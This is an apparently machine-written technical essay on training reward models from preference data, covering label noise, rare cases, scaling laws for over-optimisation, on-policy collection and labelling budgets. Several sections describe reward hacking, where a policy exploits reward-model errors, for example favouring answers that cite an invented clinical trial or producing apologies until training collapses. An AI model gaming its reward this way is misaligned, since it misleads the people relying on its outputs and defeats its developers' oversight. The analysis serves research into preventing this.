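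Preference data appear to have noisier labels than these image datasets. Feldman describes standard benchmarks as having little label noise, mostly on unusual examples, whereas agreement rates imply that at least 16% of preference labels are wrong. However, a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, which may already encode the fact that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. A model needs to memorise an example only when nothing else it has learned predicts the label, and pretraining probably makes that less common.

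### Evidence from reward models

*WorldPM* has the clearest data on how reward models learn less common patterns. Wang and colleagues divided held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. Very early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer won, and it stayed at about that level. On pairs where the shorter answer won, its accuracy began at 57% and rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the number of training pairs.

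Pairs in which the shorter answer wins are a minority but not very rare. They made up about 40% of the Stack Exchange labels that Singhal and colleagues examined. If the share was similar in *WorldPM*, where each training step used 10,000 pairs, the model had seen about 4,000 such pairs after one step. A shortage of examples cannot explain why it kept improving slowly over millions more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model first learned what was true of most pairs, then had to find a representation that also fitted the exceptions.

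The sampling arithmetic therefore gives only the minimum amount of data needed for cases that go against a common pattern. In the ibuprofen example, a majority vote of nine labels might be enough to identify the better answer, but a reward model must also learn what distinguishes this pair from the thousands in which the longer answer was better.

Results on safety are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned reward models on pairs about harmlessness. The last two columns show how much accuracy changed when the models were trained on forum votes before fine-tuning.

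| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Accuracy, 72 billion | Change with forum votes, 7 billion | Change with forum votes, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 72.7% | 69.4% | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 69.7% | 69.6% | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 62.9% | 60.5% | +0.9 | −0.5 |

The largest dataset gave the worst results, 9 to 10 points below the smallest. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and labelling, so size may not be the cause. On RewardBench's safety questions, the results for all three were within two points of one another. Still, the comparison shows that a dataset 100 times larger need not give better results on a particular kind of judgement, even when it does on most other tests.

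The forum votes changed harmlessness accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but they raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 from 60.8% to 69.3% on one coding test. Programming questions are common on Stack Exchange, and requests for dangerous help are presumably very rare there, which would explain the difference.

Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes that reward models process rare inputs in specialised groups of neurons that receive too little training. Liu gives a bound in which part of the extra error on rare inputs is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rare examples, so halving that part would take four times as many. The position paper includes no experiments, and the specialised neurons remain a hypothesis.

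If over 96% of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts were in English, as in its data overall, all other languages shared about 1,300. A language with 1% of those would have 13 prompts, enough for a reliable majority on one question at a flip rate of 25% but far too few to cover the range of questions its speakers ask. How much this matters depends on how well the reward model transfers what it learned in English to other languages. Knowledge of drug interactions should transfer better than norms of politeness.

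Annotators with uncommon preferences are a different problem because a pooled reward model can be trained on plenty of their labels and still follow the majority. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of shared features, similar to the weighted sum of Shenfeld and colleagues, and fits only the weights to each new user. This would require very little data from someone with a rare combination of common tastes. But if a group cares about something that hardly anyone in the training data cared about, the shared features may not represent it, and fitting new weights cannot add it.

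## What happens to rare errors when a policy is optimised against the reward model?

Optimisation can make a rare mistake in the reward model common in the policy's output. A reward model that overrates one response in 1,000 loses almost no average accuracy. But a policy trained to earn high scores will tend to produce such responses, and picking the highest-scoring response from a large pool will tend to select them. More preference data delays this, though the benefit grows slowly with the number of comparisons.

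### One overrated response in a thousand

Suppose a language model cites an invented clinical trial in one of every 1,000 answers to the ibuprofen question. The reward model gives these answers its highest score and ranks all the others perfectly. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so it returns an invented trial whenever the pool contains one. The chance of that is

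1 − 0.999^N

which is 64% for N = 1,024. Yet only 0.2% of random pairs include an invented trial, so the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is still at least 99.8%.

The table shows how this example changes as the pool grows. It assumes that ordinary answers have normally distributed true scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an answer with an invented trial has a true score of −2. The second column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the output has moved from the original policy. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its original probability. For best-of-N, it equals log N − (N − 1)/N.

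| N | KL divergence | Pools with an invented trial | Average true score, perfect reward model | Average true score, this reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6.2% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 23% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 64% | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| 4,096 | 7.3 | 98% | 3.6 | −1.9 |

Larger pools contain better answers, so the true score rises at first. It then falls as more pools include an answer with an invented trial, while the reward model's own score keeps rising. Researchers call this fall in the true score "over-optimisation".

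Underrating a rare kind of answer does much less harm than overrating one. If the reward model gave its lowest score to an excellent kind of answer that appears once in 1,000 samples, best-of-1,024 would pick the best of the remaining answers, which would usually be nearly as good.

Reinforcement learning has the same asymmetry between overrating and underrating a rare kind of response. At β = 0.1, overrating it by 1 multiplies its odds by about 22,000, which would raise its share of the output from 0.1% to 96% if all other responses had equal scores. Underrating it by 1 would almost eliminate it, changing only about one response in 1,000. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves more generally that errors among the highest-reward responses have by far the largest effect on how much a policy gains for a given KL divergence. In its simulations, a reward model with errors in that region looked acceptable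 at a small divergence, but the policy's win rate collapsed as the divergence grew.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more of these responses until training collapsed.

### What accuracy on held-out pairs misses

Accuracy would be a good guide to the policy's true gain if each score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives the relationship for this case. The policy's true reward always rises with its score, but by less. By the paper's formula, about a third of the apparent gain is real at 70% accuracy, half at 75% and nine-tenths at 90%. The invented trials do not follow this pattern because their errors are rare and very large, which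 a normal distribution does not allow.

Wen and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold model, which defines the true reward, and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the true reward its policy achieved was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that a more accurate copy always produced a better policy. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to very different results. Under heavy optimisation, true reward hardly fell with one gold model, but it fell for nearly every copy with another, which was trained on data with 15% of labels flipped.

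For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better response in each test pair ranked near the top by true score. Taking the test responses from the same language model that was later optimised did not consistently help, perhaps because, as in the invented-trial example, an ordinary sample of a model's responses contains few of the ones that optimisation will favour.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable responses even though the reward looked predictive on the training data. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, cites a proof that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimisation.

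Optimisation can also undo some of the averaging that makes random label errors harmless. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of poor response, each making up one sample in 100,000 and each appearing in one comparison. At a flip rate of 16%, about 160 of these kinds have a label that wrongly favours them. Together, those 160 kinds make up only 0.16% of samples, but 81% of best-of-1,024 pools would contain at least one of them. If the reward model memorised the wrong labels strongly enough to rank these responses highest, best-of-1,024 would select one from each of those pools. The 840 correct labels would not prevent this, because a single overrated response in the pool is enough.

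### The first measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. They used a 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold reward model and had it label pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and optimised policies against them. Two formulas fitted the gain in true reward, with d as the square root of the KL divergence:

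best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β describes the over-optimisation, so this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using pools of up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed its prediction for pools of up to 60,000.

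They also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. α and β did not follow a clean trend as the dataset grew, so the study gave no formula for how much extra data helps.

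All the labels in this experiment were correct, because the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as the better one. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without label noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the eventual decline to responses unlike those in the training data, where what the reward model learned no longer holds. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length.

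The experiment could not measure the harm from human biases. If annotators share a preference for confident answers and the gold model has learned it, a policy that becomes overconfident will appear to gain true reward.

Methods without a separate reward model follow a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to policies trained by DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

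### How much reward a given number of comparisons can support

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed the missing formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget, meaning the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The policy cannot move far enough to use everything the reward model has learned if the budget is too small. Once the budget is large enough that the data become the limit, optimising harder either brings no further gain or makes the policy worse. The budget should therefore grow with log M.

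Their theory treats the choice of a response as a draw from a large collection. Each response has an independent true reward from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over one that chooses without information about rewards. The part of the proof that concerns data has four steps:

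1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. The labels reveal nothing about a response that appears in no comparison, so choosing one brings an average gain of zero.
3. The policy therefore cannot do better, on average, than the best compared response that suits the prompt. There are at most 2pM of these on average.
4. The highest of m independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by no more than σ√(2 log m) on average. Allowing for the random number of suitable responses turns m into 1 + 2pM.

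The limit is the same with or without label noise because the argument for it does not depend on the labels. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every compared response could not exceed the limit.

The part about K uses a standard inequality for the KL divergence. If a policy's divergence from one that chooses without information is at most K, its gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises this bound, giving σ√(2K).

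The table applies the formula with σ = 1 and p = 1%. The last column gives the pool size at which best-of-N would use the whole budget.

| Comparisons M | Suitable compared responses, 2pM | Budget beyond which data set the limit | Largest possible gain | Pool size N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 5.3 | 3.3 | about 550 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 | about 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 | about 54,000 |

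With a hundred times as many comparisons, the pool could be a hundred times as large, but the limit on the gain would rise by only 37%. The earlier sampling arithmetic suggests why the pool can grow in proportion to the dataset. A dataset ten times as large covers responses about ten times as rare, and responses that rare start to appear in a pool ten times as large.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that some datasets and policies come close to the limit, but the guaranteed gain uses log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). The two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2 when M is extremely large, but in the last row of the table the guarantee would give a budget of 2.6 instead of 9.9. The theory is therefore better at predicting how a budget should grow than at setting its value.

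The proof of the guarantee also relies on an unusual dataset, in which every response is compared with all the others. M comparisons then cover only about √(2M) responses, or about 1,414 for a million comparisons. With so many comparisons per response, the noise averages out in each response's share of wins. Ordinary preference datasets compare most responses only once, so the noise cannot average out this way. The theory also treats each response's reward as independent of the others, so its upper limit does not strictly apply to a reward model that can generalise from similar responses.

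### Testing the square-root-logarithm law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They paired these to make 300 comparisons per prompt and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with pools of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest average true reward for each reward model.

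For the smallest model with correct labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √log M line explained 98.9% for the middle model and 97.2% for the largest. Results were similar when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

In the noisy runs, where 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, √log M explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation. For the smallest model, log M fitted these runs very slightly better. A statistical test could not distinguish between the two formulas for that model, with or without noise, but it favoured √log M for both larger models with correct labels. If a dataset grew from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons, √log M would predict 59% as much improvement as the growth from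 600 to 300,000 had brought, while log M would predict 74%.

The experiment does not separate the effect of more labels from that of more prompts. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset contained two prompts and the largest 1,000. Two prompts cover very little of what people ask, so broader coverage could account for much of the improvement. Comparing 100 prompts with 300 comparisons each against 1,000 prompts with 30 each would hold the number of labels constant and show how much the number of prompts matters.

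No people labelled the data, so the noisy labels varied only randomly around the gold model's scores and contained no shared human bias. The researchers also did not train a policy. Both of their methods chose among responses the original model had already written, whereas reinforcement learning can produce responses that the original model would almost never write. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training for future work.

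If the law holds more widely, random label errors have a small effect on the average gain. By the (1 − 2η)² rule, flipping 30% of labels leaves 16% of the data's value, which lowers √log M by about 10% for a dataset of 10,000 comparisons and 7% for one of a million. But the average gain is a poor measure of rare harm. In the theory, a response that nobody compared is of average quality, so choosing it only misses a possible gain, whereas an answer that cites an invented trial could be far worse than average.

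### Coverage and cautious scores

A single comparison can mislead a policy when the dataset has no others like it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this with an example of four responses. In terms of the ibuprofen question, suppose that citing an invented trial changes an answer's true score by −1 and that a friendly tone adds 0.1:

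| Answer | True score |
|---|---|
| Friendly, no invented trial | 0.1 |
| Plain, no invented trial | 0 |
| Friendly, invented trial | −0.9 |
| Plain, invented trial | −1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between the two answers with invented trials, and they show that people slightly prefer a friendly tone. The remaining comparison is between the plain answer with an invented trial and the plain answer without one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the answer with the invented trial wins 27% of the time. When it does, the reward model scores invented trials as good, and the policy chooses an answer that contains one. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for any n, so adding more comparisons about tone would not correct the mistake.

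Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate: the policy uses the lowest score reasonably consistent with the data instead of the most likely score, so responses with poorly tested features receive a large deduction. With 10,000 comparisons in this example, the deduction for the friendly answer with an invented trial is about 100 times as large as for the friendly answer without one. As the number of comparisons grows, the smaller deduction shrinks towards zero while the larger one stays about the same, and the policy chooses the best answer.

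Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss of a pessimistic policy is at most a constant times

√(d/n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) φ*‖

d is the number of features, φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses, and Σ records how much the two responses in each comparison differed on each feature and combination of features. The last factor is large when the best responses depend on features that the comparisons rarely tested. The coverage condition requires this factor to stay bounded. The dataset then needs to cover only what the best policy would write, because pessimism steers the policy away from other responses whose scores are uncertain. Without pessimism, errors in the score of any poorly covered response can lead to a bad policy. No method can improve on the pessimistic bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

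The proof assumes that the true score is a weighted sum of known features. For more general reward functions, the bound on the estimation error includes a term that does not shrink to zero as data grows. Pessimism also cannot correct a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses, because the reward model's scores are then wrong but have low estimated uncertainty, so the deduction is small.

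Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute for pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. But in their 2022 experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty gave no higher true reward at a given divergence than stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N by lowering the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. In one example, a long and detailed but incorrect answer to a mathematics problem scored higher than 99.8% of responses. The method flagged the answer as unusual, probably because it was not in the required format. An incorrect answer in the usual format might not have had its score lowered.

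### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

Optimisation makes rare errors common, so annotators need far fewer comparisons to collect labels on them. In the best-of-1,024 example, 64% of the selected answers cite an invented trial. If annotators compared pairs of these answers, about 46 of every 100 pairs would contain exactly one answer with an invented trial. Finding 46 such pairs among the original model's answers would take about 23,000 comparisons. Even if 16% of labels were wrong, a few dozen such pairs should be enough to show that the reward model overrates invented trials.

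This is an argument for on-policy collection, in which annotators compare responses from the current version of the policy. Meta did this with its weekly batches for Llama 2. Public datasets cannot be collected this way for each new policy. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites evidence that a small, high-quality dataset often works better than a large one with responses from outdated models.

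Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version of DPO that repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy, collects labels and updates the policy. If a batch is large enough, the update moves the policy closer to its target. The next batch then contains more of the responses that matter, which makes its labels more informative. To bring the error down to ε, the on-policy method needs a number of comparisons proportional to

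C · ln(1/ε)

where C measures how poorly the starting policy might cover the target. Any method that uses only comparisons from the starting policy needs at least the order of C/ε² in the worst case. By these formulas, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the data for on-policy collection but multiplies it by 100 for a fixed dataset.

Poor initial coverage still increases the data needed for on-policy collection, because each batch must exceed a threshold that depends on C, which can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. Kim and colleagues propose using a special design to choose some of the first batch, which removes this dependence and needs only two rounds. On-policy training also performed better in their experiments on language models, with steady gains from round to round. The theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model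 exactly, so it covers random variation in people's choices but not shared bias.

The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 gives a separate estimate of what fresh labels are worth. If a developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by

β · d · log k

where β is again the over-optimisation coefficient. Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to 16. Gao, Schulman and Hilton assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and did not test the prediction. The extra term depends only on β, so fresh rounds would reduce over-optimisation without recovering the reward lost to ordinary noise in the scores, which lowers α.

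New comparisons correct only mistakes that annotators can recognise, so they would not help if annotators believed the invented trial was real. Replacing people with an AI judge makes frequent rounds affordable, but Kim and colleagues cite evidence that a policy trained repeatedly on one judge's labels can overfit to that judge.

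## Should a labelling budget buy new pairs, repeated labels, cleaning or targeted collection?

When new pairs are cheap, most of a labelling budget should go on them. Repeated labels are better value when a pair costs more to produce than to label, which is common for rare cases. Cleaning can be better value than either if the checker makes few mistakes, but it can also remove correct labels on rare cases. Rare cases usually need a separate budget.

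### One label each or three on the same pair

Suppose annotators flip 25% of labels at random. If three of them label the same pair and the majority decides, the flip rate falls to

3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 15.6%

Under the (1 − 2η)² rule, a pair labelled once is worth 0.25 of a clean pair. A pair labelled by a majority of three is worth 0.473, or only 0.158 per label. If labels were the only cost, labelling three different pairs once each would therefore yield more information than labelling one pair three times.

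Pairs have a cost of their own, because someone has to find or write a prompt and a model has to generate two responses. If producing a pair costs c times as much as labelling it once, three labels per pair are better value when

0.473 / (c + 3) > 0.25 / (c + 1)

which is true when c is above about 1.25. The threshold is 4.1 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.3 at 16% and 0.7 at 40%. For an ordinary chatbot prompt, generating two responses usually costs less than paying someone to compare them, so new pairs usually win.

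Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) analysed this trade-off for ordinary classification in *Get Another Label?*. They found that labelling every example several times can be worthwhile when examples are costly to acquire, and that choosing which examples to relabel generally works better than relabelling them all.

A simple version of that choice is to buy a third label only when the first two disagree. This always gives the same result as a majority of three, but at a flip rate of 25% it takes an average of 2.4 labels per pair. Repeating is then worthwhile when a pair costs more than about 0.54 times as much as a label. Training on all three labels instead of their majority raises the value of the pair slightly, from 0.473 to 0.5, because a 3–0 vote then counts for more than a 2–1 vote.

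For rare cases, c can be far above these thresholds. Suppose a program can check prompts for a certain topic at $0.001 each and a label costs $0.50. If one prompt in 10,000 is on that topic, finding one costs about $10, or 20 times as much as a label. At a flip rate of 25%, labelling each such pair nine times then gives the most useful data per dollar, more than twice as much as labelling it once.

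Nine labels are usually enough to identify the better response, but not to measure how strongly people prefer it. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* how many labels are needed to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share of people who prefer one response. For shares between 30% and 70%, the number ranges from 28 labels at 75% confidence to 97 at 95% confidence. They consider this too expensive for a whole dataset.

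All of this arithmetic assumes random errors. If most annotators make the same mistake about ibuprofen, a second and third label from the same group will usually repeat it.

### Cleaning 40 million pairs

Relabelling an old pair can be worth more than adding a new one. At a flip rate of 25%, a new pair adds the equivalent of 0.25 clean pairs. If an expert with a 5% error rate relabels an old pair, its value rises from 0.25 to 0.81, a gain equal to that from 2.2 new pairs.

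Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, applied curation to 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. AI models had written at least some of the text in over 99% of the pairs. The work had two stages:

- **With people.** Over eight rounds, annotators verified a "gold" set of pairs, and AI models labelled a larger "silver" set after seeing similar gold pairs as examples. This stage produced about a million pairs.
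- **Without people.** Two reward models, one of them trained only on human-verified labels, worked with AI judges to decide which of the remaining pairs to keep.

The project began with 80,000 pairs. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to those 80,000 hardly improved the reward model. Curated data kept improving it, with the largest gains in the second stage.

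Random errors alone are unlikely to explain why the uncurated pairs helped so little. The final pipeline discarded 35% of its pairs. Even if 35% of the labels were randomly flipped, 12 million pairs would be worth about a million clean ones, at least 13 times the starting data. More likely, many pairs repeated one another or the AI models that labelled them shared the same biases. Uncurated data can be more helpful than this. In *WorldPM*, the largest reward model kept improving on objective tests throughout training on 15 million pairs from forum votes.

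The table shows average benchmark scores during the first stage. "Flipped" means the project also used rejected pairs after swapping their labels. In the last column, AI models and a reward model filtered the pairs without human guidance.

| Round | Uncurated | Filtered | Filtered, plus flipped pairs | Filtered without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
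| 5 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

By the last round, filtering with human guidance scored 6.8 points higher than no curation, and filtering without it scored 2 points higher. In a separate one-round test, human curation improved the starting reward model by 2.3 points. Filtering by AI models alone improved it by 0.1 points, which could be chance, and showing those models similar gold examples added another 0.9 points.

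Human curation improved the score more when annotators had more guidance and tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved it by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point variation between the sets of pairs used in this test. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also received a description of the task and guidance on what a good response needed. It reached 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, which required a search engine for factual claims and had an AI model run any code.

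Better tools can also reduce errors more than repeated labels do. On pairs with a fairly objective answer, people without AI tools matched the gold labels 81% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of three would match about 91%. AI models guided by human labels and similar gold examples matched 93%. This comparison favours the AI models somewhat, because the annotators who made the gold labels had also used AI tools. On subjective pairs, the guided models matched 84% of the gold labels, about the same as the 85% expected from a majority of three people.

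Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at a cost of $8,000 to $84,000. Some of the researchers worked as annotators without pay, so the full cost of the labour was higher.

They also suggest how to divide a $50,000 budget. In their example, $25,000 buys 50,000 gold labels at $0.50 each. The other $25,000 is meant to buy 500,000 silver labels at $0.05 each and several million automatic checks at $0.01 each, but the silver labels alone would cost $25,000. Buying half as many silver labels would leave enough for 1.25 million checks.

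### Flipping suspicious labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had already tried flipping suspicious labels on a smaller scale in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset, presenting the pairs in a different order each time. For each pair, they averaged how far the ten models scored the chosen response above the rejected one, and called this average the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning the models on average scored the rejected response higher.

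Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by preference strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than guessing on held-out data, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels of the weakest 20% made those pairs useful for training.

Part of this result follows from how the groups were made. The weakest pairs contradict the patterns in the rest of the data, so a model trained on them will learn the opposite patterns and do badly on ordinary held-out pairs, even if its training labels were correct. GPT-4's labels on a validation set provide a more independent check. They matched the original labels on 16.4% of the 500 weakest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero and 95.6% of the 500 strongest. But GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases,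 such as a bias towards long answers.

Many pairs near zero had no clear winner, so flipping their labels doesn't correct an error. In one, a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses only asked what kind the user wanted.

Whether to flip a suspicious label or drop the pair depends on how often flagged labels are wrong. If a share w of them are wrong, flipping them all leaves a share 1 − w wrong, so each pair is worth (2w − 1)² of a clean one. In a test by Liu and colleagues, people agreed with 92% of the flips made by the two Skywork reward models together, which makes a flipped pair worth 0.71 of a clean one. People agreed with only 57% and 61% of the flips made by two older reward models, which would make each pair worth 0.02 to 0.05. Mixing so many nearly random labels with good ones could make the dataset less useful, so dropping the pairs would be safer.

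Adding flipped pairs to the final 26 million raised the average score of the largest Skywork model from 85.8 to 88.6. Liu and colleagues did not thoroughly check the flipped pairs, and they warn that some of the new labels may be noisy or unrepresentative.

A less drastic option is label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues also used. It treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right:

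loss = (1 − α) · loss(recorded label) + α · loss(other label)

At α = 0.1, the best-fitting score difference for a single pair is 2.2, so increasing the difference beyond that does not improve the fit. This reduces the damage from wrong labels and keeps rare pairs in the dataset.

### Large score gaps or small ones

Some researchers advise keeping pairs whose two responses have very different scores, while others advise labelling pairs whose scores are close.

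Lin and colleagues argue for choosing pairs whose two responses have a large gap in reward score. They trained a reward model on human labels from HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by score gap and trained new reward models on the top 40 to 90%. They then used each reward model to train a policy. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the chosen response in the dataset. The last two columns give the best result among several subset sizes.

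| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (top 40% of pairs) |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (top 60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (top 50%) |

With 512 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points, so the gains for the two larger policies are more convincing than the gain for the smallest policy. Keeping less than about half the data generally made results worse. Lin and colleagues think the reward model learned too simple a preference from the remaining pairs.

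Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They calculate the error that comes from training on one label per pair instead of the true share of people who prefer each response. For a pair with a score difference of Δ, the squared error is

(1 − p)² · Δ², where p = σ(Δ)

The product (1 − p)²Δ² is 0.02 at a difference of 3, 0.07 at a difference of 1 and 0.002 at a difference of 0.1. By this measure, very close pairs do less harm than pairs with a difference of 3. Lin and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they multiply the average of (1 − p)² by the average of Δ², which is valid only if the two are uncorrelated.

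Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, reached the opposite conclusion to Lin and colleagues. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from a Llama 3 model trained with DPO and chose which pairs to label by the score gaps implied by the policy. Labelling the pairs with the smallest gaps gave better policies than labelling random pairs, and labelling those with the largest gaps gave worse ones. When there were several rounds of training, buying more labels in the early rounds worked better than buying more in the later ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) also favours small gaps.

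The source of the labels could explain some of the conflict. Lin and colleagues used pairs labelled by people, whose choices on close pairs can be little better than chance. When GPT-4 relabelled a sample, it matched fewer than half of the original labels in the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Yang and colleagues labelled their pairs with a fixed reward model, so even very close pairs had consistent labels.

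Noisy labels do not fully explain why pairs with large gaps work better, however. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) assumed access to an "oracle" reward model to remove other differences between earlier studies. Pairs with large gaps still gave consistently better results, especially for smaller language models. The 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often worked as well as the full dataset.

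The two sides also measure different gaps. An oracle measures the true difference between two responses, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the difference the policy had learned so far. A small learned gap can mean that the responses are almost equally good, or that the policy has not yet learned what separates them. The most useful pair would have a large true gap and a small learned one. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) selects pairs this way and reports better results than earlier measures. But its estimate of the true gap comes from a reward model, which may be wrong about the rare cases the policy has yet to learn.

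The best gap also depends on what the labels need to teach. Suppose two responses differ in one feature, such as accuracy, and this creates a true score difference of t. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one label gives about the importance of that feature is proportional to

t² · σ(t) · (1 − σ(t))

This is 0.0025 at a difference of 0.1, 0.20 at 1, 0.44 at 2.4 and 0.17 at 5. It peaks at 2.4, where about 92% of people choose the better response. Smaller differences barely test the feature, and much larger ones produce almost the same label every time. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences was not the best group to train on.

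Close pairs are more useful for ranking a fixed set of responses without using their features. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated annotators who compared 100 items. Its best method repeatedly paired items when the winner was hard to predict, and it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a standard Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 comparisons, or 350 per item, to do better. Most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison, so the method would suit a small set of important responses better than a large collection of new prompts.

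### How a filter removes rare cases

A filter that drops every pair on which the reward model disagrees with the label assumes that the reward model is usually right. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, both for common prompts and for a rare kind. The reward model picks the better response on 95% of the common pairs. On the rare kind it follows a misleading pattern, such as preferring the longer answer, and is right only 20% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', the filter has these effects:

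| | Common pairs | Rare kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct labels dropped | 5% | 80% |
| Share of all pairs kept | 86% | 26% |
| Flip rate before filtering | 10% | 10% |
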